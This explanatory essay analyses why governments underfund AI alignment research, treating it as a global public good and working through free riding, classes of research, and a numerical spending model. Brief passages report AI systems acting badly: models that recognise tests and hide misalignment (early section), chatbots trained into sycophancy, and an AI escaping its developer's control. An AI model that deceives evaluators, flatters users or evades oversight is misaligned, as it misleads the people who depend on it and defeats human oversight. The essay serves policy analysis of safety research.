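# Government underfunding of AI alignment research as a global public good

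## Alignment research, public goods and the free-rider argument

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Developers train a chatbot rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They score its outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The problem arises because the system learns to do what scores well, which may differ from what anyone wanted.

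Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users whether or not they are right, is a current example. People often rate agreeable answers highly, so training on those ratings can make a chatbot sycophantic even though its developer did not intend it. This is a nuisance for most people but dangerous for some. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and Casper, Mindermann and Galeev as lead writers, includes research on chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs among its mental health priorities. It also lists a harder detection problem, which is that some models can tell when researchers are testing them and may hide their misalignment, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of alignment than it used to be.

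Alignment research is one part of AI safety research, which *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes as work on reducing the risks of both misuse and accidents. A model that helps a criminal write working malware is doing what its user asked, so preventing this requires safeguards. The Singapore agenda includes filters for child abuse material, screening of commercial DNA orders and faster repair of software flaws, none of which is alignment research.

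Capability work, by contrast, aims to make AI more powerful. Capability spending here also includes money for making AI more available or more widely used, such as computing infrastructure and industrial subsidies. The line between capability and alignment work is blurry. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts safety work by how easily it separates from capability work. Testing protocols, auditing tools and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate, but technical alignment research is not, partly because it requires an advanced understanding of AI. A system that follows instructions more faithfully is also a better product, so a ministry could describe a grant for that research as either alignment or capability spending.

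Philanthropists, AI companies and governments all fund alignment research. Governments do so through research grants and AI security institutes, which test advanced models and do or fund research on their risks. Companies have a commercial reason to pay, since customers avoid unreliable products. But many of the possible harms fall on people who are neither the company nor its customers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may therefore invest too little in research to reduce them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, which is the standard argument for public research grants. Governments may also invest too little, because the research each one funds benefits other countries too.

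### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that non-payers cannot be prevented from using. For example, if Bob pays for a streetlight in the lane he shares with Sally, she can walk home by its light too. Her use leaves him with no less light, and he has no practical way to stop her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates the free-rider problem with a radio station, but its numbers apply equally well to a lamp. Bob and Sally each value the lamp at 100, and it costs 150. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building, and if they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 while Sally gains 100. Sally therefore does better by keeping her money, whether Bob pays (100 against 25) or not (0 against a loss of 50). Bob can reason in the same way, in which case neither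 pays and the lamp isn't built.

Free riding means paying less than one otherwise would because others' payments bring the same benefit. If nobody pays for a street lamp, then strictly speaking nobody is free riding, because there is no lamp to benefit from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats this as one form of the problem, in which incentives prevent the good from being produced at all. In the other form, some people pay, others free ride, and the group gets less of the good than would be efficient. Both forms can arise with research. If no country funds work on a question, no country is free riding, even if the same incentives explain why none of them funds it.

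Within a country, governments usually solve the free-rider problem by taxing the people who benefit from a public good, such as a street lamp, and using the money to provide it. The benefits of a global public good cross borders, so no single government can tax everyone who gains. *What Are Global Public Goods?* (Chin, 2021) gives the metric system as an example, because anyone can use it without leaving less for others. Scientific ideas are generally global public goods too, unless a patent protects them. A laboratory in Seoul can use a published method for reducing sycophancy that British taxpayers funded, although some alignment work stays inside companies or is of little use without access to their models.

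Research funding can be set at any level. The first dollars can go to the most promising projects, so each further dollar tends to bring a little less benefit than the one before. The global optimum is the level of spending at which one more dollar brings the world exactly one dollar of benefit. This is a version of a condition that the economist Paul Samuelson made famous and that Chen and Zeckhauser restate. It says that the value of a little more of the good, summed across all parties, should equal the cost of providing it.

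A country's national optimum is the spending that is best for its own residents, given what other countries spend. Suppose the next dollar of research would bring 30 cents of benefit to residents of the country that pays and $1.20 to everyone else. The world would gain 50 cents on net, but the paying country would lose 70 cents, so a government that considered only its own residents would have stopped spending before that point. Once other countries have funded the best projects, a further dollar buys less, so the national optimum falls and the country can free-ride on their spending.

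### The argument

Applied to alignment research, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The results of alignment research benefit countries that did not pay for it.
2. Governments mostly count benefits to their own residents.
3. So each government funds less than the global optimum would require of it.
4. No international body compels governments to pay more, or compensates those that do.
5. This explains why governments spend so little on alignment research today.

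Parts of this argument are about a decade old. A blog post from the research group AI Impacts (2016) applied the theory of global public goods to safe advanced AI and noted that no world government exists to impose rules on countries. Ho and colleagues say in a footnote that AI safety, being a public good, "may be underfunded by default". Blomquist and colleagues explain that nations, companies and research institutions all underinvest because they expect to benefit from one another's efforts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes much the same point.

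Most of these works discuss safety measures in general, so they don't separate two problems that the philosophical literature distinguishes. One is getting people to give up resources to produce something, and the other is getting them to refrain from doing something. A government that makes its companies delay a risky model is exercising restraint, and it may lose ground to a rival that does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this trade-off between domestic capability and safety measures that slow development. Funding a study of sycophancy, by contrast, takes money and some researchers' time. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* holds that agreeing on such research and sharing much of its output often puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage. The worry about an AI race is therefore mainly about restraint, and it does not by itself show that countries will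 underfund research. The two problems do overlap somewhat, since Blomquist and colleagues note that a state may hesitate to put resources into safety if it expects its rivals to put theirs into offensive capabilities.

The first two premises are hard to dispute as long as they keep the word "mostly". Published findings do cross borders, and governments do give foreign aid, but no finance ministry weighs a foreigner's benefit equally with a citizen's. The third premise follows from them, though it leaves open how far each country's funding would fall below the global optimum. A country that expects a large share of the benefit will fund more than one that expects a small share, and may even find the work worth funding alone. AI Impacts put the technical side of the problem in the same class as asteroid defence, where a single country's best effort can serve everyone and is often in that country's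 own interest. Cooperation is also easier in small groups. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, while a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the cost to the rest. Only a handful of countries develop the most advanced AI, so their position is closer to that of the two neighbours.

The economist Nordhaus (2018) writes in *Climate change*, his Nobel lecture, that international law gives a majority of countries no way to make the others share in managing a global problem. Chin adds that global institutions, where they exist, often lack the authority to tax. Her example is the Paris climate agreement, under which rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance and chronically fell short. But countries sometimes cooperate without compulsion. Nordhaus counts the Montreal Protocol, which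 limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a success. He reports that scholars attribute this success to benefits far larger than the costs and to effective institutions.

### The free-rider gap and the domestic gap

The fifth step is an empirical claim about why present budgets are low, and it does not follow from the other four. Those steps show that total spending would fall short of the global optimum even if every government did exactly what was best for its own residents, but not that governments are doing so. A low budget does not by itself show why a finance minister refused to fund alignment research. She might have refused because other countries were already paying for it, but she might equally have refused because she had never heard of it, because the benefits would arrive after the next election, or because the firms asking for data-centre subsidies had better lobbyists.

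Writing about the environment, Nordhaus argues that the difficulty with national public goods is getting political institutions to respond to a diffuse public interest over concentrated private ones. With global public goods, the difficulty is that each nation receives only a small fraction of the benefits of its own actions, so even the most democratic country would do very little on its own. A good can have both problems. Chin observes that many governments struggle to supply public goods even within their own borders, and she attributes part of the general undersupply to people's habit of weighing present costs more heavily than later benefits.

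Two gaps keep the explanations apart. The free-rider gap is the difference between the global optimum and the total when every country spends its national optimum. The domestic gap is the difference between a country's national optimum and what it actually spends. Take some invented figures. Say the global optimum is 100, governments actually spend 5, and they would spend 40 between them if each served its own residents well. The free-rider gap is then 60, and the remaining 35 is a domestic failure. Now change the 40 to 6. The free-rider gap grows to 94, domestic failure shrinks to 1, and free riding explains nearly everything. Actual spending is the same in both cases, so the explanation turns on the middle figure, which appears in no budget and which someone has to estimate. (For the sum to come out exactly, each national optimum must assume that the other countries are at theirs. While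 the others underspend, a country's own best level is likely to be higher.)

A treaty, or a pooled fund to which several governments contribute under common rules, addresses the free-rider gap. It would do much less about a domestic gap, because a government that neglects its own residents' interest in alignment research has little reason to join.

One way to test the free-rider argument is to estimate how much a country should spend for its own benefit and compare that with what it does spend. Shulman and Thornley provide a starting point for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Using published risk estimates, they put an average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis,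 even if it counts only people alive today, would justify far more spending on prevention than the government now undertakes. They call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and their argument covers catastrophe prevention in general, so they give no figure for alignment research. But if their conclusion holds even roughly for alignment research, the United States spends less on it than its own interests justify, and free riding cannot explain that gap.

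Another test is to compare countries. If free riding drives budgets, large countries should spend a larger share of national income than small ones, because they keep more of the benefit. Chen and Zeckhauser found that larger nations offered much more relative to their national incomes in their pledges for the Paris climate conference. Free riding should also lead to crowding out, in which one government spends less when another spends more. If alignment budgets showed neither pattern, it would be hard to argue that free riding keeps them low.

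## Which parts of alignment research are public goods

The free-rider argument assumes that alignment research benefits countries that did not pay for it. This is truer of some results than others, depending on who can use them.

A public good is non-rival (one party's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep non-payers out). Blomquist and colleagues give international examples of goods with both properties, one or neither. A stable climate has both. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because they are open to everyone, but a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the rest. A satellite network is a club good because it can take on another user without depriving existing ones, but its operator can lock people out. An oil reserve has neither property and is a private good.

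Blomquist and colleagues point out that the money, computing power and specialist staff used in research are both rivalrous and excludable. A researcher who works in London this year is not available to a laboratory in Tokyo. The knowledge research produces is hardly ever rivalrous, so whether it is a public good depends mostly on whether someone can keep it from others.

### Five cases

| Type of work | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can anyone keep others out? | Classification |
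|---|---|---|---|
| Published theoretical result | No | No | Public |
| Open-source testing tool | Not the software, though test questions can wear out | No | Public |
| Published training method that also improves products | No | No | Public, with a private gain for the payer |
| Unpublished method inside a company | No | Yes, while the secret holds | Private in practice |
| Pre-release test whose results one government sees | No | Yes | Private in practice, or a club good if the government tells its allies |

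Theoretical results are the clearest example of a public good in alignment research. Suppose a mathematician proves that a certain way of training AI systems cannot produce one that behaves well only during tests. Once she posts the proof, a laboratory in any country can rely on it, and she cannot take it back. Academic journals can charge for access, so Blomquist and colleagues count them as club goods, but AI researchers have usually posted their papers and code for free.

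Testing tools are nearly as clear an example of a public good. Inspect is free software from the UK's AI security institute for running tests on AI models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that an international network of such institutes used Inspect and a Singaporean tool, Moonshot, in a joint testing exercise. Most of the network's members had not paid to develop either tool.

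Unlike the software, a set of test questions can wear out with use. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well because it has already seen them. The test is then less informative for everyone, and someone has to keep writing new questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) classes benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, as public goods that will be undersupplied without public money or a coordinated industry effort. It adds that the problem gets worse as models improve, because accurate tests matter more and cost more to produce.

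Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of an alignment method that also improves products. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns from their choices to score the first one's outputs during training. Researchers developed the method to train systems towards goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, and it also helped turn raw text predictors into chatbots that people would pay for. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that makes models perform better. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023), a later variant that added feedback from an AI model gave a better combination of harmlessness and helpfulness than human feedback alone. Anyone can read the papers on these methods, so the knowledge is public even though companies profit from it.

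A method that a company keeps secret is strictly a club good with one member, because the company excludes others from using it even though their use would take nothing away from the company. Blomquist and colleagues expect this secrecy to be temporary, with safety findings eventually influencing practice across the field. Until then, a foreign country benefits from the method if its residents use the company's products, but gets little if they use a rival's. When a government funds research inside companies, the publication terms of the grant therefore help determine whether the research is a public good or a club good.

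Governments could also require leading AI companies to release small versions of their large models, so that outside researchers can do safety work on them. *Position* (2025) proposes such a law and estimates that complying would take a company one extra training run, in which the small model learns to imitate the large one. This would help only if findings from the small model also hold for the large one, as the proposal assumes.

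The US government has recently moved towards withholding AI test results from the public. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Two months later the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The administration has since refused to give key documents about the scheme to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Hacking tests measure a dangerous ability rather than alignment, but a government could withhold alignment test results in the same way.

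Even a secret test may benefit foreigners. If it leads a developer to fix a flaw before release, users in every country get the safer model, though they can't check the test result or build on it. Blomquist and colleagues make a related distinction between safe AI, which they treat as the underlying public good, and the tools for achieving it, which may be excludable or rivalrous.

### Research that partly pays for itself

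Economists use the term "joint product" when one activity yields two kinds of output. Alignment research can yield a private gain for whoever pays for it and a public benefit for everyone else. Say a study would cost $10 million and bring the rest of the world $30 million in benefits. If it would also earn a company $12 million by improving its chatbot, the company will fund it without a grant. If it would earn the company only $2 million, the company would lose $8 million and will not fund it. The public benefit is the same in both cases, but a government grant affects whether the study happens only in the second. In the first, the grant mostly replaces money the company would have spent.

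Underfunding should therefore be worst for exploratory research with no product use. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, makes the most detailed case for this. Algorithms spread to other firms more easily than physical assets do, so the firm that pays for a discovery captures only part of its value. Research costs are also fixed and upfront. A research programme costs the same whether the firm serves a million customers or a billion, so when competition splits the market, each firm has fewer customers from whom to recover the cost.

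Customers reward some safety work. Chatbots sometimes present invented claims as fact, and a firm that solved this would win business from its rivals, so Trout expects companies to work hard on it. Preventing a rare catastrophe would not reliably give a firm this advantage. Trout classes refinements to human-feedback training as incremental work that firms already do, and attempts to build systems that are safe by design or come with mathematical guarantees as exploratory work that would need scientific breakthroughs.

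The argument is plausible, but Trout infers the shortage from these features rather than measuring it. The nearest real-world comparison he finds is research on whether competition reduces firms' spending on pollution control, which has produced conflicting results. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research more priority. The survey measured opinions about safety research as a whole, so it doesn't show how the shortage divides between exploratory and product-related work.

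Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the paper, favours compulsory insurance as a remedy. Insurers would have a reason to fund safety research because they pay for accidents, and a single insurer covering all the leading developers would capture much of the benefit. But he concedes that insurers would not fund entirely new approaches to building AI that are irrelevant to their customers' existing products. Insurance would therefore help least where his argument predicts the largest shortage, and he says that public grants remain essential.

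Governments may share AI companies' bias toward research with commercial uses. A country with a large AI industry gains jobs and tax revenue from research that improves its companies' products, but not from a proof that has no product use.

### What experts consider worth funding

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers which technical areas most deserve more work. Of the 515 people invited between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded. The survey's 105 areas included computer security, so its scope was closer to AI safety research as a whole than to alignment alone.

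Respondents rated the areas they knew on two scales from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. It was tractable if about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages to rank the areas. These are some of the results:

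| Area | Importance | Tractability | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
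| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

Forecasting ranked first overall, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities. All but one respondent rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. Traditional machine-learning theory, such as research on why very large networks work as well as they do, ranked near the bottom.

The survey did not ask respondents to rate how underfunded each area was. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that testing for dangerous abilities is "undercapitalized", but this is their own judgement. The most direct evidence of underfunding comes from written comments, in which five of the 31 respondents who favoured the top-ranked approaches named a lack of funding for top talent as the main obstacle. The scores are also rough, because many come from three or four people, who were often rating their own field. Only one respondent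 gave government as their main affiliation.

The definition of tractability partly explains why the ranking might seem to conflict with the case for exploratory research. Tractability was judged on a budget of two years and $10 million, so work that needs ten years or $100 million will score badly, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge from models, a long-standing alignment problem, scored well on importance but much lower on tractability.

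That does not make a strong case for machine-learning theory, which experts also rated as less directly relevant to large-scale harms. A published theorem can fully meet both criteria for a public good and still do little for safety, because the criteria concern who can use a result, not how valuable it is.

Empirical research can also lack a product use. Few customers choose a chatbot because someone checked whether it could hide its abilities during a test. Companies do run such checks, but O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may want to understate what its model can do to meet regulatory standards. The areas experts ranked highest therefore include work that companies have little commercial reason to fund.

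### Adoption

A published method protects people only if developers use it, and using it costs them money. To adopt a new way to reduce sycophancy, for example, a company would have to spend computing and staff time, and it might lose customers who enjoyed the flattery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that firms have less reason to invest in safety measures when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. So the incentives that discourage companies from funding safety research can also discourage them from using it.

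Blomquist and colleagues distinguish between problems that a single breakthrough can solve and problems where safety depends on the weakest participant. Discovering a better training method is closer to the first kind, because only one team has to succeed, but getting developers to adopt it is closer to the second, because one careless developer can cause harm across borders. They add that the expertise needed to implement good safety practices is scarce.

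The objection that developers may not adopt a method affects how much the research is worth more than who can use it. If only half of developers will adopt a method, its expected benefit falls for the country that funded it and for everyone else, and so does the globally optimal level of spending on it. The problem is worse for countries that do not host the leading developers. Britain can fund a method but cannot order an American company to train its models with it. Human-feedback training spread without such an order because it improved products. Exploratory work lacks that advantage, so it may be hard to fund and slow to reach users.

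### Research that helps rivals

Some safety research also makes AI more powerful, a dilemma Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". For example, better tools for seeing how a model works can help people supervise it but also help them build more capable and riskier systems. The overlap also lets developers present capability work as safety work, a practice known as safety-washing.

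A government may count a rival's benefits as a loss instead of ignoring them, which can do more damage than ordinary free riding. Suppose a project would cost a country $10 million and bring it $12 million in benefits, but would also strengthen a rival's AI, which its government counts as a $5 million loss. The government will then either drop the project or keep the results secret. Persuading other countries to share the cost would not solve this problem, because the government objects to sharing the results.

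Other findings are dangerous to share because of what they reveal. Testers use special techniques to draw out a model's best performance. One example from Bucknall and colleagues is telling a model to think step by step, which improved results on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. A study of how AI might attack a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of its weaknesses.

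These risks vary widely between types of work. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can most easily cooperate on shared safety protocols and on ways to verify claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used. They consider joint infrastructure and testing harder, but they think that general testing software like Inspect probably exposes nothing sensitive, and that tests for false or biased content are safer to share than tests for hacking ability.

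In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Americans stood to gain from fewer Soviet accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. An alignment method that met both conditions would be worth giving to a rival.

Safety research might also encourage companies to take more risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between AI companies and examines what happens when each unit of safety work becomes more effective. In one case, the companies raise the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 61%. Across the cases with more effective safety work, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the gain in safety, which weakens the case for safety research but does not overturn it. The model holds each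 company's safety effort fixed, however, and companies might respond differently if they could change it.

### Limits of the public-good label

Blomquist and colleagues apply the term "public good" at three levels: to the safety of AI systems and the tools for testing them, to scientific knowledge about safety, and to institutions and procedures, such as plans for responding to accidents. They do not settle on one definition, and the international statements they review also differ. Scientists who met in Venice in 2024 focused on safety protocols and verification methods, while that year's Manhattan Declaration focused on scientific understanding. Alignment research belongs mostly to the second level, scientific knowledge. Blomquist and colleagues leave open whether such knowledge is itself a public good or a means to one, much as medical knowledge is a means to public health.

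They also warn that the label can have bad political effects. A handful of companies and states build the most advanced AI, and describing safety as a shared global responsibility may help them avoid their own responsibility. Companies that expect to pay for research and then give away the results may do less of it. Poorer countries, which had little part in creating the problem, may suspect that safety rules will hold back their development, as many did in climate negotiations.

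One alternative is to treat AI safety as a matter of national security. Blomquist and colleagues think this could attract more attention and money, but could also narrow the range of risks considered and make international cooperation harder. The American testing scheme, for example, concentrates on hacking, and the government has withheld key documents about it.

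## How free riding lowers total spending

At the global optimum, the benefits of the last dollar of research, summed across all countries, equal its cost. Paul Samuelson set out this condition in a 1954 paper on public spending. If country i gets MBᵢ dollars of benefit from one more dollar of research, the condition is

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = 1

A country that counts only the benefits to its own residents stops adding funding when its own marginal benefit, MBᵢ, falls to 1, even though the sum of all countries' marginal benefits is still above 1. Samuelson traced the theory behind the condition to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the preceding 75 years.

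When countries decide separately how much to spend on alignment research, they spend less in total than would be best for them as a group. The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly the benefit of extra spending declines and on how much of that benefit each country receives.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose AI might cause a catastrophe, and spending reduces the risk according to the formula

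d(X) = (1 − f)·d₀ + f·d₀·e^(−aX)

Here X is total spending by all countries, d₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, f is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and a is the effectiveness of spending. Each equal addition to X removes the same proportion of the remaining removable risk, so returns diminish. V is the value to the world of avoiding the catastrophe. All amounts of money are expressed as shares of one year's world income.

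The world wants to minimise the expected loss plus the spending, V·d(X) + X. One more dollar brings a benefit of a·f·d₀·V·e^(−aX). Setting this equal to 1, as Samuelson's condition requires, and solving for X gives the global optimum:

X* = ln(a·f·d₀·V) / a

The economic model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same risk formula, and its baseline values give a = 6.93 and f·d₀·V = 0.6. These values mean that spending 10% of a year's world income would halve the removable risk, and that the world would give up 60% of a year's income to eliminate it. The first dollar spent therefore brings $4.16 of benefit (6.93 × 0.6). The benefit of each additional dollar declines, reaching $1 when spending is 20.6% of world income.

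Now let each country decide for itself. A country with a share s of the value V gets only that share of the benefit from each dollar. If countries value money linearly, meaning that the last dollar they give up hurts no more than the first, only the country with the largest share pays, and total spending is

X = ln(s·a·f·d₀·V) / a

or zero if the bracket is below 1. Take a country with 26% of the value, roughly the American share of world income. It gets $1.08 back from the first dollar, so paying is only just worthwhile, and it stops at 1.1% of world income, or 4.3% of its own. If ten equal countries share the value instead, each gets 42 cents from the first dollar, and nobody pays anything.

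| Who shares the benefit | Total spending (% of world income) | Shortfall from the optimum | Removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government for the whole world | 20.6 | 0 | 76% |
| Two equal countries | 10.6 | 10.0 | 52% |
| One country with 26%, the rest smaller | 1.1 | 19.4 | 8% |
| Ten equal countries | 0 | 20.6 | 0% |

Small countries pay nothing because each country would stop contributing once total spending reached a certain level, whoever provided the money. That level is highest for the largest country, so once it has spent that much, another dollar is worth less than a dollar to every other country too. Varian derives the same result in *System Reliability and Free Riding* for people who maintain a shared computer system, where the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work.

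Subtracting one formula from the other gives the free-rider gap:

X* − X = ln(1/s) / a

The gap between the global optimum and what the paying country spends doesn't depend on the size of the risk, as long as somebody still pays. A bigger risk raises both by the same amount. If the removable risk doubles, the optimum rises from 20.6% to 30.6% of world income and the 26% country's payment rises from 1.1% to 11.1%, so the gap stays at 19.4%. Convincing that country's government that AI is more dangerous would therefore make it pay much more, but would leave it just as far short of the optimum.

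If ten equal countries spend nothing, the whole shortfall is a free-rider gap, but if the country with 26% of the value spends nothing, it also has a domestic gap of 4.3% of its income.

A country might also pay less by committing early. Varian shows that when contributors act in turn, the first can sometimes gain by paying nothing and leaving someone who values the good less to fund it. Suppose again that the removable risk is twice as large, and that the second-largest country has 17% of the value. If the largest country could commit to paying nothing, the second-largest would spend 5.0% of world income. The largest would be better off than if it had paid 11.1% itself, though total spending would be less than half as much. Such a commitment is hard to make believable because governments write new budgets every year. Once the second-largest country had paid, the largest would gain by adding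 more, and the second-largest, knowing this, would have reason to wait.

### How far to trust the figures

The spending levels in the example are much less reliable than the pattern. They are too high because the example assumes that losing a dollar hurts the same at any income. Jones's own version assumes that it hurts more as people get poorer, which lowers the optimum from 20.6% to 15.8%. The same adjustment roughly halves what the country with a 26% share spends.

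The figures also depend on measuring effectiveness relative to world income, although Jones calibrated the model with American figures. Suppose instead that halving the removable risk takes 10% of the income of the country with 26% of world income. Each dollar is then nearly four times as effective. As shares of world income, the global optimum drops to 10.4%, the country spends 5.3%, and the gap shrinks from 19.4% to 5.1%. Free riding then removes about half of the optimal spending, rather than nearly all of it.

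Units of time matter even more. Jones values the risk against one year's income but measures effectiveness against ten years' income. If both used ten years' income, the first dollar spent would bring the entire world only 42 cents of benefit, so the optimal spending under this formula would be zero. The example avoids the mismatch by measuring everything as a share of one year's income, which amounts to assuming that spending is ten times as effective as Jones supposes.

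The result that ten equal countries spend exactly nothing also comes partly from the formula. In practice, a research budget can begin with a few cheap and unusually promising projects, so the first million dollars may be worth far more than the formula implies. Even a small country might find a project worth funding for its own benefit. The spending in Jones's model also covers anything that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, not only alignment research.

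These changes don't alter the direction of the effect. When the benefit is divided among more countries, the largest of them stops paying sooner, and total spending falls further below the optimum.

### Three ways contributions combine

The example assumes that dollars from Seoul and London add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways. Varian illustrates the possibilities with a city's defences. If safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If it depends on the wall's lowest point, the least diligent builder determines how safe the city is. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, a single builder's best effort is enough.

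*Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) sorts global public goods in the same way, into aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. The AI Impacts essay *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016) reproduces Barrett's classification, and the examples below come from it. The last column gives Varian's results for parties that act separately.

| How contributions combine | Examples | Who determines the outcome |
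|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | Slowing climate change, protecting the ozone layer | The party with the highest benefit relative to cost |
| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | The party with the lowest benefit relative to cost |
| Single best effort | Asteroid defence, knowledge | The party with the highest benefit relative to cost |

Free riding is hardest with a weakest-link good. When ten identical countries try to eradicate a disease that will return if any of them stops vaccinating, a country that leaves the work to its neighbours loses the benefit too. If all ten raise their efforts together, each pays a tenth of the cost and gets a tenth of the benefit, so what is best for each is also best for the world, and the free-rider gap can disappear. But if nine expect the tenth to do nothing, their own vaccination campaigns look pointless, and all ten may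 do nothing. When the countries are not identical, the one with the least to gain sets the level of effort for all of them.

When a public good depends only on the best single effort, everyone except the provider can free-ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people who contributed in turn. As predicted, free riding was most common when only the best effort counted and least common when the weakest did.

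This is consistent with Barrett's view that countries can often supply single-best-effort goods without help. Nearly every country can free-ride on asteroid defence while one country still builds it, as long as that country gains more than the whole project costs. Blomquist and colleagues apply the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" to states in this position, but warn that great powers acting without coordination could still make an AI race worse. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book, adds that such goods still tend to be in short supply because leaders would rather let another country pay if it can afford to.

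### Finding a method

Discovering an alignment method looks like a single-best-effort public good. Wulfsohn groups the technical problems of controlling a superintelligent AI with asteroid defence, so he expects that governments would probably make a substantial attempt to solve them.

That prediction rests on Wulfsohn's assumptions that governments, rather than companies, lead the development of superintelligence and that they are not racing each other. He considers a race likely enough to worry about, because each country would see another's success as a security threat. He also fears that leaders would try to keep the technology's benefits for their own countries or allies. Preventing this requires what Barrett calls mutual restraint, as with the non-use of nuclear weapons, and research funding alone does not produce it.

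The comparison with asteroid defence is also imperfect because engineers can choose a design for deflecting an asteroid and estimate its cost, whereas nobody knows which line of alignment research will work. The world therefore needs many attempts, even if it needs only one success. Suppose each project independently has a 10% chance of solving a problem. The chance that every project fails is 90% with one project, 35% with ten, and 12% with twenty. Each extra project cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion, whichever country pays for it. This is the same pattern as in the risk formula above, where contributions add up.

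Research projects are not independent, since teams learn from one another's results and often make the same mistakes. But as long as the outcome is uncertain, a country is usually deciding whether to fund one more attempt rather than whether to buy the whole solution, and it may stop well before the world would want it to. This problem arises even when only the single best effort counts, if a government can choose how large its effort should be. Varian finds that the outcome is then the same as when contributions add up. So a country that could find the answer alone may still not spend enough looking.

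### Getting every developer to use it

How well adoption protects people depends on the least careful developer for some harms but not for others. When one company makes its chatbot less sycophantic, its own users benefit whatever its rivals do, so each company's adoption adds to the total. But an AI system that escapes its developer's control could harm people who have never used it, so everyone's safety from that kind of accident may depend on the least careful developer. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an analysis of one company's safety policy, argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other developers might still release dangerous ones.

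*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion, observes that a developer that slows down for safety bears the cost while society at large gets the benefit. The finding that identical parties choose the right level of a weakest-link good is therefore little help here. In a weakest-link problem, the developer with the least to gain from safety relative to its cost sets the level, which could be very low.

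*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a rough idea of how much one company can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. In its model of an AI race, every company initially devotes 50% of its computing power to research, and the risk is 75%. If one company cuts that share to 0.06%, the level the companies would choose jointly, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would follow if every company cut to 0.06%. The model concerns the pace of research rather than the adoption of an alignment method, but a method that slowed its users down would face a similar problem.

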